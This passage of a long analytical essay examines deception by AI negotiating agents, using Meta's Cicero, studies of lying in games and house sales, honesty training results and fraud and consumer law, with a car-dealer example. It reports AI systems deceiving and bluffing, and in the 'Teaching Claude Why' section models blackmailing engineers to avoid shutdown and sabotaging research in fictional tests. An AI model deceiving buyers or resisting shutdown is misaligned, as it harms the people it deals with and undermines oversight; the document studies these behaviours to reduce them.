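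A filter stops fewer lies than its catch rate suggests when a planner chooses among the drafts that pass. Suppose a planner picks from ten drafts, as Lewis and colleagues' did, and always rates lies highest. Suppose also that one draft in ten is a lie and the filter catches 65 per cent of lies. Each draft then has a 3.5 per cent chance of being a lie that passes the filter. The chance that at least one such lie is among the ten drafts is 1 − 0.965¹⁰, or about 30 per cent, and in that case the planner will send one. This is a worst case, because lies don't always look profitable to the planner, but it means that developers have to test the filter with the planner running.

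### How Cicero tied its talk to its plans

In Diplomacy, seven players hold private conversations in pairs, then reveal their moves at once. In one exchange Meta published, Cicero, playing Germany, offered France a deal in return for Munich and Holland. France asked to take Liverpool and not to be attacked over London. Cicero agreed, and France promised to withdraw from Munich.

Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program. The language model was trained on 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 online games. The planner predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's. Before Cicero wrote to a player, the planner gave the language model an "intent", which consisted of the moves Cicero planned to make that turn and the moves it was trying to get the recipient to make.

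To teach the model to follow intents, the developers had to label millions of old messages with the moves they referred to. Using the moves that players actually made would have mislabelled lies. If a player had promised support and then attacked, the model would have learned to promise support when planning an attack. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports that the team avoided this by training the labelling program only on turns that seemed truthful, leaving out the 5 per cent most likely to contain lies. They found those turns by estimating how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn. On 194 test messages, the final labelling program identified the moves under discussion 97 per cent of the time.

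The language model still learned from lies, but with labels showing what each lie had promised. During a game, the planner gave it Cicero's real plan, so it mostly wrote what someone with that plan would honestly write. Diplomacy experts judged unfiltered messages from 126 situations and found 93 per cent consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83 per cent for a version without intents.

This made Cicero's statements fairly reliable when it made them. But the planner recalculated every time Cicero sent or received a message, so a sincere statement could be out of date within minutes. When Cicero suggested a move to another player, the planner also chose the one that would help Cicero most from those the player might plausibly make.

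### What Cicero's filters caught

Every draft then went through several filters:

| Filter | What it blocked | Share of drafts blocked | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nonsense classifiers | Contradictions, impossible moves, mixed-up names | 53% in live games | Caught 83% of nonsense in a set of 362 messages |
| Intent filter | Messages that contradicted Cicero's plan | 19% in live games | Caught 65% of 20 contradictions |
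| Value filter | Strategically poor messages | Three drafts out of eight, when the choice mattered | Experts preferred the surviving message 62% of the time |
| Offensive-language list | Insults and hostile phrases | 0.2% of a sample | None |

The developers couldn't use a standard toxicity classifier, because "Let's attack France" and "Why did you stab me?" are ordinary remarks in Diplomacy. Instead, they started with a public list of offensive words and added hostile phrases from the training games. They also prompted their own model with an aggressive message followed by an opening such as "He's such a..." to see which insults it produced.

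The word list flagged three of about 1,300 draft messages, though a table in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* gives four of 1,330. The number is low mainly because the model was seldom rude. It doesn't show how many insults the list missed, and the developers say only that their measures stopped most of the bad behavior. A word list is easier to use in car sales, where an honest pitch contains few words that sound like threats.

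The intent filter is more relevant to lying. It estimated how likely Cicero's planned moves seemed from the conversation with and without the draft message, and blocked the draft if it made those moves noticeably less likely. To set the threshold, the developers used 1,013 messages from five games against people, 20 of which contradicted Cicero's planned moves. The filter caught 13 of those 20 (65 per cent), but it also blocked about 238 of the other 993 (24 per cent). Only about 5 per cent of the messages it blocked, 13 of about 251, contradicted the planned moves.

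Most of this comes from the rarity of contradictions. If π is the share of messages that are bad, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of good messages that it blocks, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The filter caught 65 per cent of contradictions but also blocked 24 per cent of good messages. Because only 2 per cent of messages were contradictions, only about 5 per cent of the messages it blocked were contradictions. If half of all messages had been contradictions, that figure would have been 73 per cent. At the actual rate, the filter could have blocked only 1.3 per cent of good messages if half of its alarms were to be correct. Any filter for lies will raise mostly false alarms when the agent seldom lies, unless it blocks very few good messages.

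Low precision matters less when, as here, the system can simply draft another message after a false alarm. The filter would have reduced contradictions from 2.0 per cent of messages to 0.9 per cent. A Diplomacy expert examined the blocked messages from five games and found that most weren't clear contradictions, but were poor or empty enough that the conversation was better without them. The 65 per cent figure is uncertain because it is based on only 20 contradictions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 85 per cent. The developers also measured it on the same messages they had used to set the threshold.

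False alarms would do more harm if they mainly blocked informative messages. A bland reply like "ok" seldom contradicts anything, so a filter can make an agent vaguer, which can help a seller conceal information. Cicero's developers checked for this effect in their nonsense classifiers. Filtering shortened the median message by 7.3 per cent, but by only 1.7 per cent among messages of at least 30 characters, so Cicero stayed reasonably specific.

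The value filter worked against candour. Because Cicero's messages reflected its real plans, it sometimes told players that it was about to attack them. To prevent such leaks, Cicero wrote eight drafts, predicted how the recipient would play after reading each, and calculated how well its own planned moves would then turn out. If the drafts differed enough, it discarded the worst three and picked one of the others at random. This is safer than always sending the best draft because it is less likely to favour bad messages that the other filters missed.

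A filter that discards messages that would hurt the agent's position is reasonable in a board game, where nobody expects an enemy to announce an attack. In a car sale, the same filter would discard "The previous owner crashed it" and keep "This car has had one owner". The agent would not have lied, and the dealer could truthfully say that a filter checked every message. A regulator would therefore need to know how the filter scores messages as well as whether the agent has one.

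Testing filters in simulation can also mislead developers. Against six simulated players that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0 per cent with its nonsense filters and 35.8 per cent without them. These players responded mostly to the number of friendly messages they received, and Cicero could send more without the filters. The developers warned against relying on such tests. A dealer who tested filters on simulated buyers might see a similar result and turn the filters off.

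### Was Cicero honest?

In 40 games against 82 people who didn't know it was a machine, Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent of the available score, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. Its developers described it as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed after reading transcripts of these games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would help defend the North Sea if anyone invaded. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could go ahead. In another case, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then suggested to Germany that they attack England. After a ten-minute outage, Cicero told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

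The last example shows the limits of blocking phrases. Cicero's developers knew it invented facts about its personal life, and they compiled a list of about 100 words and phrases to block, including "timezone" and "internet". No list of that size can cover every excuse a person might give for being away.

In a Reddit question session, Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but didn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents. A forum post, *we need to talk about cicero*, calls this the "strategic flexibility" framing. This defence could explain many broken promises, since the planner kept recalculating. It doesn't fit the North Sea case well, because Cicero had agreed to the invasion before it reassured England.

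But that case doesn't prove that Cicero planned the deception either. In fast games like these, a separate machine handled the conversation with each player independently. One machine could have been agreeing to an invasion while another produced the reassurance that players usually give, though the result for England was the same. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which doesn't require an intention to deceive. By that definition, the reassurance would count if it was part of a pattern, but a few selected examples can't show how common the pattern was.

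*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often players deceived each other in 24 new games. In each game, two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that some opponents were machines. The people marked their own lies and the messages they suspected were lies. A program also extracted the moves that players promised and compared them with the moves they made.

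| | Cicero writing to people | People writing to people | People writing to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 6,960 | 2,276 | 5,151 |
| Broken promises about moves, per message | 0.76% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% | Not applicable |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% |

Cicero broke its promises about half as often as people broke theirs to one another. These counts are rough, because only 51 per cent of the broken promises flagged by the detection program were real, and it found 71 per cent of those that occurred. The comparison still holds if the program made similar errors for Cicero and for people. People nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, and its attempts to persuade them succeeded half as often as those made by other people. Perhaps its contradictions made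 it look dishonest, or perhaps people are quicker to suspect a machine.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games anyway, apparently because it was better at choosing moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could send messages. Some sent ordinary English, some sent only information about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Players who sent the most useful kind of message gained 0.2 more of the 34 scoring territories than those who sent random messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 territories.

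In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, calls Cicero's talk "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is doing. That goes too far, because Cicero seldom broke a promise. The games between copies of Cicero also can't show how much it gained from talking to people. Meta had already found that talking more to a copy had a negligible effect on the result.

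The two sets of findings are compatible, because even a low rate of broken promises can produce plenty of examples. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in Meta's 40 games, and at a rate of 0.76 per cent, about 40 of them would have contained a broken promise. Park and colleagues show that Cicero sometimes deceived people badly, and the 2024 study shows that it deceived people less often than human players did, at least about moves.

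That last condition matters because Cicero's design controlled moves. An intent was a list of moves, so it couldn't express a conditional promise such as "I'll defend you if anyone invades", a false excuse or a pretence of friendship. The program that counted broken promises had the same limitation, so it tested Cicero where it was likely to be most honest. The program also missed human lies of those kinds, and it isn't clear whether Cicero or the human players would look worse if it had counted them.

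The car dealer could still learn from the design, because tying the language model to a real plan seems to have done more for Cicero's honesty than filtering did. An agent whose messages reflect the dealer's records needs less filtering than one that has learned to write whatever sells. Cicero also did well without making many false promises in a game famous for lying. However, its strength was in its moves, and a car salesperson can only make offers.

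### Can a buyer's software spot a lie?

People are poor at detecting lies in Diplomacy. In the 2024 games, they sent one another 45 deliberate lies and caught five. They suspected 162 messages in total, so only 3 per cent of their suspicions were right, little better than the 2 per cent expected from picking messages at random.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector that looks for offers that are too good to be true. It uses Cicero's own estimates of how good each position is to calculate three quantities, which they call bait, switch and edge. For the claim about the airbags, they could look like this, where B is the buyer's gain and D the dealer's:

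- bait = B(buy, claim true) − B(walk away, claim true)
- switch = B(buy, claim true) − B(buy, claim false)
- edge = D(buy, claim false) − D(walk away, claim false)

Suppose the price is $20,000, the car is worth $21,000 to the buyer with certified airbags and $17,000 without, and the dealer would accept $18,000. The bait is $1,000, the switch $4,000 and the edge $2,000. All three are positive, so a lie about the airbags would profit the dealer and harm the buyer, who has reason to be careful. But the values would be the same for an honest dealer whose mechanics had certified the airbags, so the buyer can't tell from them whether the dealer has lied.

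The detector therefore combines these quantities with the message's wording. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, from games between people, it performed very differently from Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 is a general language model, and it received the message, the state of the board and Cicero's prediction of the sender's moves.

| Detector | Share of lies caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
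|---|---|---|
| Bait, switch and edge, with wording | 23.8% | 95.0% |
| The same, with moves extracted by people | 30.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1, asked whether the message was deceptive | 55.1% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1, comparing promised and predicted moves | 6.5% | 14.7% |

When asked directly, Llama flagged 45.5 per cent of all messages. Only 9.5 per cent of those it flagged were lies, which is nearly worthless because flagging at random would have given 8 per cent. This was a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a current one would probably do better. The specialised detector caught 19 lies with one false alarm, a message from Germany, which could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word.

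The detector's alarms were less reliable on a sample from Meta's much larger collection of games, where people checked them against the players' moves and found 72.7 per cent correct. The detector also missed three quarters of the lies in the first test. Of the 61 it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal about moves, so it had nothing to calculate. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the 842 lies in the collection that supplied their test messages and found that only 286 were about moves. The others included false excuses, pretended loyalty and withheld information.

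A buyer's assistant and a dealer's filter need different kinds of detector. The assistant interrupts a person, who will soon ignore it if most of its warnings are wrong, so a detector that catches only a quarter of lies could be useful if its warnings are nearly always right. The dealer's filter should catch as many lies as possible, because wrongly blocking a draft delays the reply by only a fraction of a second. The filter also has access to the dealer's records, which the assistant lacks.

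### Why insults are easier to catch than misdirection

A reader can usually recognise an insult from the message alone, so people can label thousands of examples to train a classifier, which will work about as well for one dealer as for another. Recognising misdirection requires facts that aren't in the message. "This car has had one owner" may be a fair description of one car but distract buyers from a crash in another car's history. If the sentence is misleading in 5 per cent of the advertisements that use it, a classifier that reads only the sentence can do no better than give every instance a 5 per cent chance of being misleading, however much data its developers collect.

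The six test sentences require increasingly more information:

| What the agent writes | What a filter would have to know | How well a filter could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Anyone with half a brain would have signed by now." | The sentence | Well with a classifier, badly with a word list |
| "I can't go below $20,000." | The dealer's real limit | Well, if it recognises every way of stating a limit |
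| "Our mechanics certified the airbags last month." | The service record | Well, if the record is accurate |
| "Another buyer is coming to see it at four." | The list of appointments | Well, if the list is accurate |
| "$20,500, take it or leave it." | What the agent will do if the buyer refuses | Badly, unless the program enforces the offer |
| "This car has had one owner." | The accident record, the conversation so far and what the buyer will infer | Badly |

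A filter with access to the records could check each factual claim against them and block any it couldn't confirm. This is a better test than asking a language model whether a message seems deceptive, and it would catch three of the lies. The filter would also have to check the finished sentence, as the BEDA games showed.

As with Cicero's promises, whether the ultimatum is a bluff depends on what happens later, so no filter can detect a bluff from the sentence alone. The dealer's program could, however, make the ultimatum true by preventing the agent from accepting less from that buyer afterwards. It could also block the sale of a car that the agent has promised to hold. Cicero had no such constraints, and its planner could still choose different moves after every message.

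The one-owner line would pass every check against the records. To block it, a filter would have to predict that the buyer will now think the car has never crashed, and check that belief against the car's history. Cicero's value filter similarly predicted how a player would react to each draft, but it used the prediction to protect Cicero's interests. A developer could use the same method to discard drafts that would strengthen a buyer's false beliefs. The result would depend on how well the simulated buyer matched the real one, since a buyer who had already read the accident report wouldn't be misled. If the dealer knows about a defect, it would be simpler to have the program disclose it at the start of every conversation than to look for every sentence that might hide it.

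## Do safety-screened models stay honest when they are told to win?

Someone who doesn't want to build filters could look for a model that already behaves well. BEDA, by Li and colleagues, relies partly on this approach, along with curated training data and decoding constraints against harmful content.

Judging by the technical details, these safeguards amount to little. The screened models are ordinary commercial and open ones, including GPT-3.5 and the chat versions of Llama. The training data went into small programs that estimate what the other player believes. For the burglar game, these data came from 400 examples in which two copies of GPT-3.5 played against each other. Li and colleagues left the language model that writes the messages unchanged, so better data could hardly have made its messages more civil. They set its temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable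 word each time but doesn't discourage harmful content. Li and colleagues may have done more than they describe, but they report only how often and how efficiently the agents succeeded, not how often the agents insulted, threatened or lied.

Without BEDA's help, the same screened models misled the burglar in 36 to 80 per cent of games. Asking them to reason step by step, or to reflect on their answers, lowered the average from 57 to 53 per cent, but the effect varied widely. With step-by-step reasoning, the larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 80 to 64 per cent, while the smaller one's rose from 48 to 63. These mixed results are weak evidence that reflection made the models more scrupulous. Li and colleagues excluded outputs that broke the required format, which may have removed any outright refusals.

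It would be unfair to call this a failure of the screening. A message suggesting the wrong container has no slurs or dangerous instructions in it, and most people would happily mislead a burglar about where they keep a watch. But if screening looks only for harmful content, it will also pass a seller's false claim that a car has had one owner.

Other developers rely on screened models in the same way. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a list of 31 persuasion strategies. The share of simulated donors it persuaded to give to charity rose from 55 to 83 per cent. For future use, they propose three layers of protection, of which only the first, a safety-trained model such as GPT-4o, already existed. The other two are a detector for harmful pressure and a person who approves messages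 in sensitive cases. In the experiment, about a quarter of GPT-4o's messages appealed to emotion and 1.6 per cent applied time pressure. The planned detector is supposed to flag both strategies when they go too far.

### What safety training covers

In the usual form of safety training, people or another model compare answers to the same prompt. Developers train a preference model to predict which answer they will favor, then train the language model to write answers that the preference model scores highly. The language model learns to refuse from requests for help with a weapon, and learns to tell the truth and admit ignorance from factual questions. In most of these examples, it is talking to the person it is supposed to help.

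In a car sale, neither side asks for anything a model would normally refuse, since the buyer wants to know about a car and the dealer wants a good price. The dealer's agent has to apply what it learned about honesty towards users to a buyer whose money it is trying to get.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had misbehaved in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of the models' safety training had been ordinary chat, but in the tests they used software tools on their own. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model tends to fall back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, which includes science fiction about dangerous AI.

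In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This matters to a dealer, who would probably give the agent its own name and personality. The test did not involve selling, so the effect may not carry over, but the dealer should at least test the agent under the name customers will see.

### Announcing an attack

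In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had twenty copies of GPT-5 mini, a commercial model, play a competitive game. Each agent managed industry and an army while drawing on a shared natural environment. Agents could attack their neighbors, and everyone lost if the environment ran out. Each agent could announce whom it would attack on the next turn, or that it would attack nobody. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents did.

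When agents were given no instructions about lying, 44 per cent of their announcements were false, compared with 65 per cent when they were told they could lie. Most false announcements were bluffs, in which an agent announced an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked a different neighbor. Permission to lie doubled the share of diversions from 17 to 34 per cent. Letting agents see how truthful their neighbors had been barely changed the overall rate of false announcements.

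Bhandary and colleagues counted any mismatch between announcement and action, so the 44 per cent doesn't measure lying in Kim and colleagues' sense. An agent might sincerely announce an attack, lose half its army before its next turn, and sensibly call the attack off. Cicero's broken promises raise the same problem. The increase of 21 percentage points is better evidence of deliberate deception, since permission to lie shouldn't make agents change their minds much more often.

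Bhandary and colleagues found that agents promised peace and then attacked in 0.4 to 2 per cent of announcements, and they see this as a sign that the agents avoided the worst kind of betrayal. But that is a share of all announcements. If agents seldom promised peace, they could have broken a much larger share of those promises.

Bluffing in a war game is no worse than bluffing in Diplomacy, so the agents' behavior doesn't show bad character. The wording of their instructions made a large difference, which is the useful finding for a dealer. No agent was told not to lie, so we can't tell from the experiment how well a ban would have worked. A dealer who writes "get the best price" and says nothing about honesty is in a similar position to the researchers in the 44 per cent condition.

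### Measuring what the buyer ends up believing

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models in situations closer to the car sale. Pairs of models played out four kinds of conversation: a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and the book, hat and ball game. In the house task, the seller knew five facts, such as whether the house had a garage and whether the neighborhood was quiet.

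Their measure, belief misalignment, compares the listener's beliefs with the facts before and after the conversation:

M = (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n.

Here φ lists the facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The listener's beliefs are b₀ before the speaker's n messages and bₙ after them, and ‖ ‖ means the sum of the errors. A positive score means the listener has moved away from the truth. In one example, an honest seller corrects a buyer's two false beliefs in three messages and scores (0 − 2) / 3, or −0.67.

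The measure can detect deception that contains no false statement. In another example, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen. The sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel", and the customer wrongly concludes that it has one. Two measures in which a judge looks for or rates deceptive statements give this agent a score of zero.

The measure can also fail to flag the one-owner line as misleading. Suppose the buyer is 50 per cent sure the car has had one owner, which is true, and 60 per cent sure it has never crashed, when in fact it has. The errors are 0.5 and 0.6, a total of 1.1. Hearing that there was one owner removes the first error but raises the second to 0.8, so the total falls by 0.3 and the line counts as informative. If the measure tracked only the crash, the same line would score +0.2, an increase in error. The result therefore depends on which facts someone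 chooses to list, and the formula gives a crash no more weight than the number of owners. In the examples Abdulhai and colleagues give, a language model also estimates each belief as either 0 or 1, so a rise from 60 to 80 per cent wouldn't register.

Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. The next best measure, how much beliefs change in any direction, reached 0.74. With so few conversations, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 could be chance.

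### Safety training helped advisers more than sellers

Abdulhai and colleagues compared models before and after instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests and usually includes safety training. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that listeners were further from the truth. These are the results for two sizes of Llama 3.1:

| Task | Smaller model, before → after | Larger model, before → after |
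|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.33 |
| Charity appeal | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Books, hats and balls | 0.33 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.31 |

Scores improved in the advice and charity tasks and got worse in the house sale, the task most like the dealer's. This fits the idea that safety training works best in roles that resemble its examples. But instruction training also makes models better at pursuing a goal, and Abdulhai and colleagues suggest the untrained models may have been too inept to use strategy. They also say trained models often become more deceptive in the book, hat and ball game, but these figures don't support that claim.

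The paper's abstract says that safety-trained models deceive "at a rate of 43%". But the published figures are average scores rather than rates. The average is 0.41 for the six instruction-trained models and 0.43 for the two without instruction training.

A stronger instruction to win didn't reliably make models more misleading. When Abdulhai and colleagues told the sellers to convince the buyer "at all costs", five of the eight models misled buyers less than under the ordinary instructions, which already told them to persuade the buyer to visit. Telling sellers to be honest clearly helped two models and clearly hurt three. The larger instruction-trained Llama scored 0.75 when told to be honest and only 0.47 when told to lie.

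Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models told to be honest may add so many caveats that they confuse the buyer. That could happen, but it would be surprising if sellers misled buyers more when trying to be honest than when trying to lie. It seems at least as likely that the measure is unreliable, and the models are several generations old, so this experiment can't settle whether a simple instruction to be honest works.

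### Training a seller not to mislead

Abdulhai and colleagues then tried to train a small Llama model to stop deceiving buyers. As the seller, the model held whole conversations about the house with a simulated buyer and received a score at the end. The score rewarded success and penalized misleading the buyer, and the researchers also tried versions that did only one of these. Scoring the whole conversation matters because a false impression can build up over several messages that each look harmless.

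| Seller | Task score | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-trained model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of sample conversations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Learning from labelled examples, success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Learning from labelled examples, success and low deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Practice conversations, low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

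The last version cut belief misalignment from 0.49 to 0.11, which Abdulhai and colleagues report as a 77.6 per cent reduction. They say this involved no significant sacrifice, but its task score fell by about a quarter, which a dealer might consider significant. The version that learned from examples labelled only for success did no better at the task, so the loss may have come from this kind of training rather than from honesty. Honesty also ought to lower the score somewhat, because a buyer who needs a backyard shouldn't visit a house without one.

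Training a model to imitate filtered conversations halved belief misalignment with almost no loss. A dealer may find this the most attractive result in the table, because the method needs only good examples and no practice sales.

The percentage reduction depends on where the scale starts. Raw scores in the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled that range evenly to run from 0 to 1, a conversation that left the buyer's beliefs no better or worse would score 0.67. The standard model, at 0.49, would already have left buyers slightly better informed on average, and the training would have taught it to tell them much more. That would be good for buyers, but a 77.6 per cent drop in the score would not mean that the model told 77.6 per cent fewer lies.

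Abdulhai and colleagues describe the house's features as fixed, and they mainly varied what the buyer wanted. A seller could therefore have learned to disclose the facts about one house without becoming honest in general. The simulated buyer was also trusting, so we can infer little from the training about how the seller would treat a buyer who pushed back.

### Teaching the reasons for good behavior

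Anthropic's experiments examine whether good behavior carries over. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of material, then measured how often, in fictional scenarios, it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training material | Size | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
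| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The first set of examples was almost identical to the tests but helped little. Adding explanations of why the AI resisted worked much better. In the most efficient material, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user asks for advice about a situation where breaking a rule or evading oversight would help them reach a reasonable goal, and the AI answers carefully. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values, misbehavior rose to 19 per cent.

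The advice-trained model also did best on a broader set of tests. Training on scenarios like the original ones didn't reduce misbehavior on separate audits, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that this training can be risky because it improves the score without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never committed blackmail in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

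This is a reason for caution about the house seller, whose training and testing were very similar. A car dealer who trains an agent on thousands of honest answers about airbags may get one that is honest about airbags but not about other things. The dealer could instead train the agent to advise human salespeople, for instance on whether to mention a crash when the buyer hasn't asked, and to explain its answer. This approach is promising, but nobody has tested whether it would make the agent itself sell honestly.

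Related work suggests that the order of training matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values their developers wanted them to have, before the usual alignment training. Two models could then adopt different values from identical alignment training, depending on the earlier documents. A supplier's statement that a model has "had safety training" is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a new role.

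### Screening a model or rewarding honesty

A developer could screen a model and then train it to win, or reward it for honesty while it learns to win. With the first approach, the model starts out with safety training, but the later training doesn't reward it for staying safe. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* had instructions to be truthful, yet training them to please an audience usually made them somewhat less accurate.

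Kutasov and colleagues offer some evidence for screening, because their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, that training also included exercises in avoiding harm, and it put much less pressure on the model's values than training on thousands of car sales scored only by price would.

Rewarding honesty directly reduces the incentive to deceive, but only for deception the developer can detect. In the earlier car sale, suppose the agent's score is the share it captures of the $3,000 between the dealer's limit and the buyer's. An honest sale at $19,500 scores 0.50, and a lie raises the price to $20,500 and the score to 0.83. Subtracting 1 for each lie a judge catches removes the advantage of lying if the judge catches more than a third of lies. If the same judge catches only one misleading truth in ten, a misleading truth that raises the price by the same amount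 gains the agent 0.33 and incurs an average penalty of 0.10.

Training would then favor the one-owner line over the lie about the airbags. The developer could raise the penalty above 3.3, but every false alarm would take away more reward than the agent could get from any sale, and it might learn to say very little about the car. A measure of the buyer's beliefs, such as the one Abdulhai and colleagues propose, is a better basis for the penalty than a count of false statements, provided the measure includes the crash and gives it enough weight.

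The two approaches work best together. Safety training that explains its reasons may help in situations the penalty doesn't cover, and the penalty discourages dishonesty while the agent learns to sell. Even then, the dealer would have to test the finished agent in its selling role and test it again after changing the model, because models from the same company can differ in honesty, as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 did in the vending simulations.

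## What do the law and developers' own rules forbid?

Even if a dealer tests an agent carefully, it may still give a buyer false information. The consequences depend mostly on laws that predate AI negotiators, along with a few newer statutes and the rules AI companies set for their own models.

### Fraud, and the lie that usually escapes it

In the United States, state courts make most of the law on fraud. Many judges follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law. Under the Restatement, a buyer suing for fraud must prove that the seller made a false statement of material fact, meaning one that a reasonable person would consider important to the decision. The buyer must also prove that the seller knew the statement was false or baseless and wanted the buyer to act on it, and that the buyer justifiably relied on it and lost money as a result.

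The lie about the airbags fits easily. Suppose the buyer paid $20,000 for the car, which would be worth $21,000 with certified airbags but is worth $17,000 without them. Depending on the state, a court might award $4,000 (the car's value as described minus its real value) or $3,000 (the price minus its real value). Lawyers' fees could use up either sum, so many buyers would never sue.

A seller who falsely says "I can't go below $20,000" usually isn't liable for misrepresentation. Courts tend not to treat a bargainer's limit as a material fact, and they expect buyers to know that sellers exaggerate it, so a buyer who relies on the claim does so at their own risk.

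Inventing a rival buyer is much riskier for the dealer, though it may look like the same sort of bluff. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had falsely claimed that someone else had offered more. Whether another offer exists is a fact, and the tenant had no easy way to check it.

Under the Restatement, a true statement can also be fraudulent if the speaker knows that what it leaves out makes it materially misleading. The one-owner line could well qualify, especially as an answer to a question about accidents. But sellers often have no general duty to volunteer bad news, so a dealer may be safer saying nothing about the car's history than using part of it to hide the rest.

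### Lawyers have the exemption in writing

Nearly every state has adopted some form of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct for lawyers. Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. According to a comment on the rule, some statements in negotiation "ordinarily are not taken as statements of material fact" by convention. These include estimates of price or value and statements about what settlement a party intends to accept.

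The American Bar Association's ethics committee said in Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006) that a lawyer may exaggerate a client's unwillingness to compromise. But an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit will cost $100 per employee when the lawyer knows it will cost $20.

This is close to Kim and colleagues' view that a lie is wrong only when it breaches an invitation of trust, since both depend on what listeners expect by convention. It works best between two lawyers, who have both learned the convention. It's a poor model for a dealer's website, where the seller has bargained thousands of times and the customer may be buying a first car.

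The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from "knowingly" making false statements of material fact to others. A landlord's lawyer who lets an AI agent negotiate with tenants may not break that rule if the lawyer doesn't know that the agent's statements are false. Other rules still require lawyers to supervise the help they use, and the association applied them to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024).

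### Consumer law asks less of the buyer

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The commission's 1983 policy statement defines a practice as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The commission doesn't have to prove that a seller meant to mislead anyone or that a particular buyer relied on the statement. Its Used Car Rule also forbids dealers to misrepresent a car's mechanical condition. Only the commission can enforce these federal rules, but many states have similar laws that allow buyers to sue.

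This standard might prohibit the lie about the lowest price, which fraud law usually allows. Under the policy statement, misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. If many buyers believe a chatbot when it states a limit, the dealer can't defend the lie simply by saying that everyone knows sellers exaggerate. A court could therefore use the survey Kim and colleagues proposed, which would measure how far people believe an AI seller's stated price.

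European consumer law is more explicit about misleading truths. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, factually correct information counts as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive consumers and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The one-owner line fits that description almost exactly. The directive also prohibits aggressive practices, and abusive language is one factor in judging whether a practice is aggressive. But a practice is aggressive only if it significantly impairs the buyer's freedom of choice, which a single remark about half a brain probably wouldn't do.

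### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, breaks the article into four conditions, all of which must be met for a practice to be banned.

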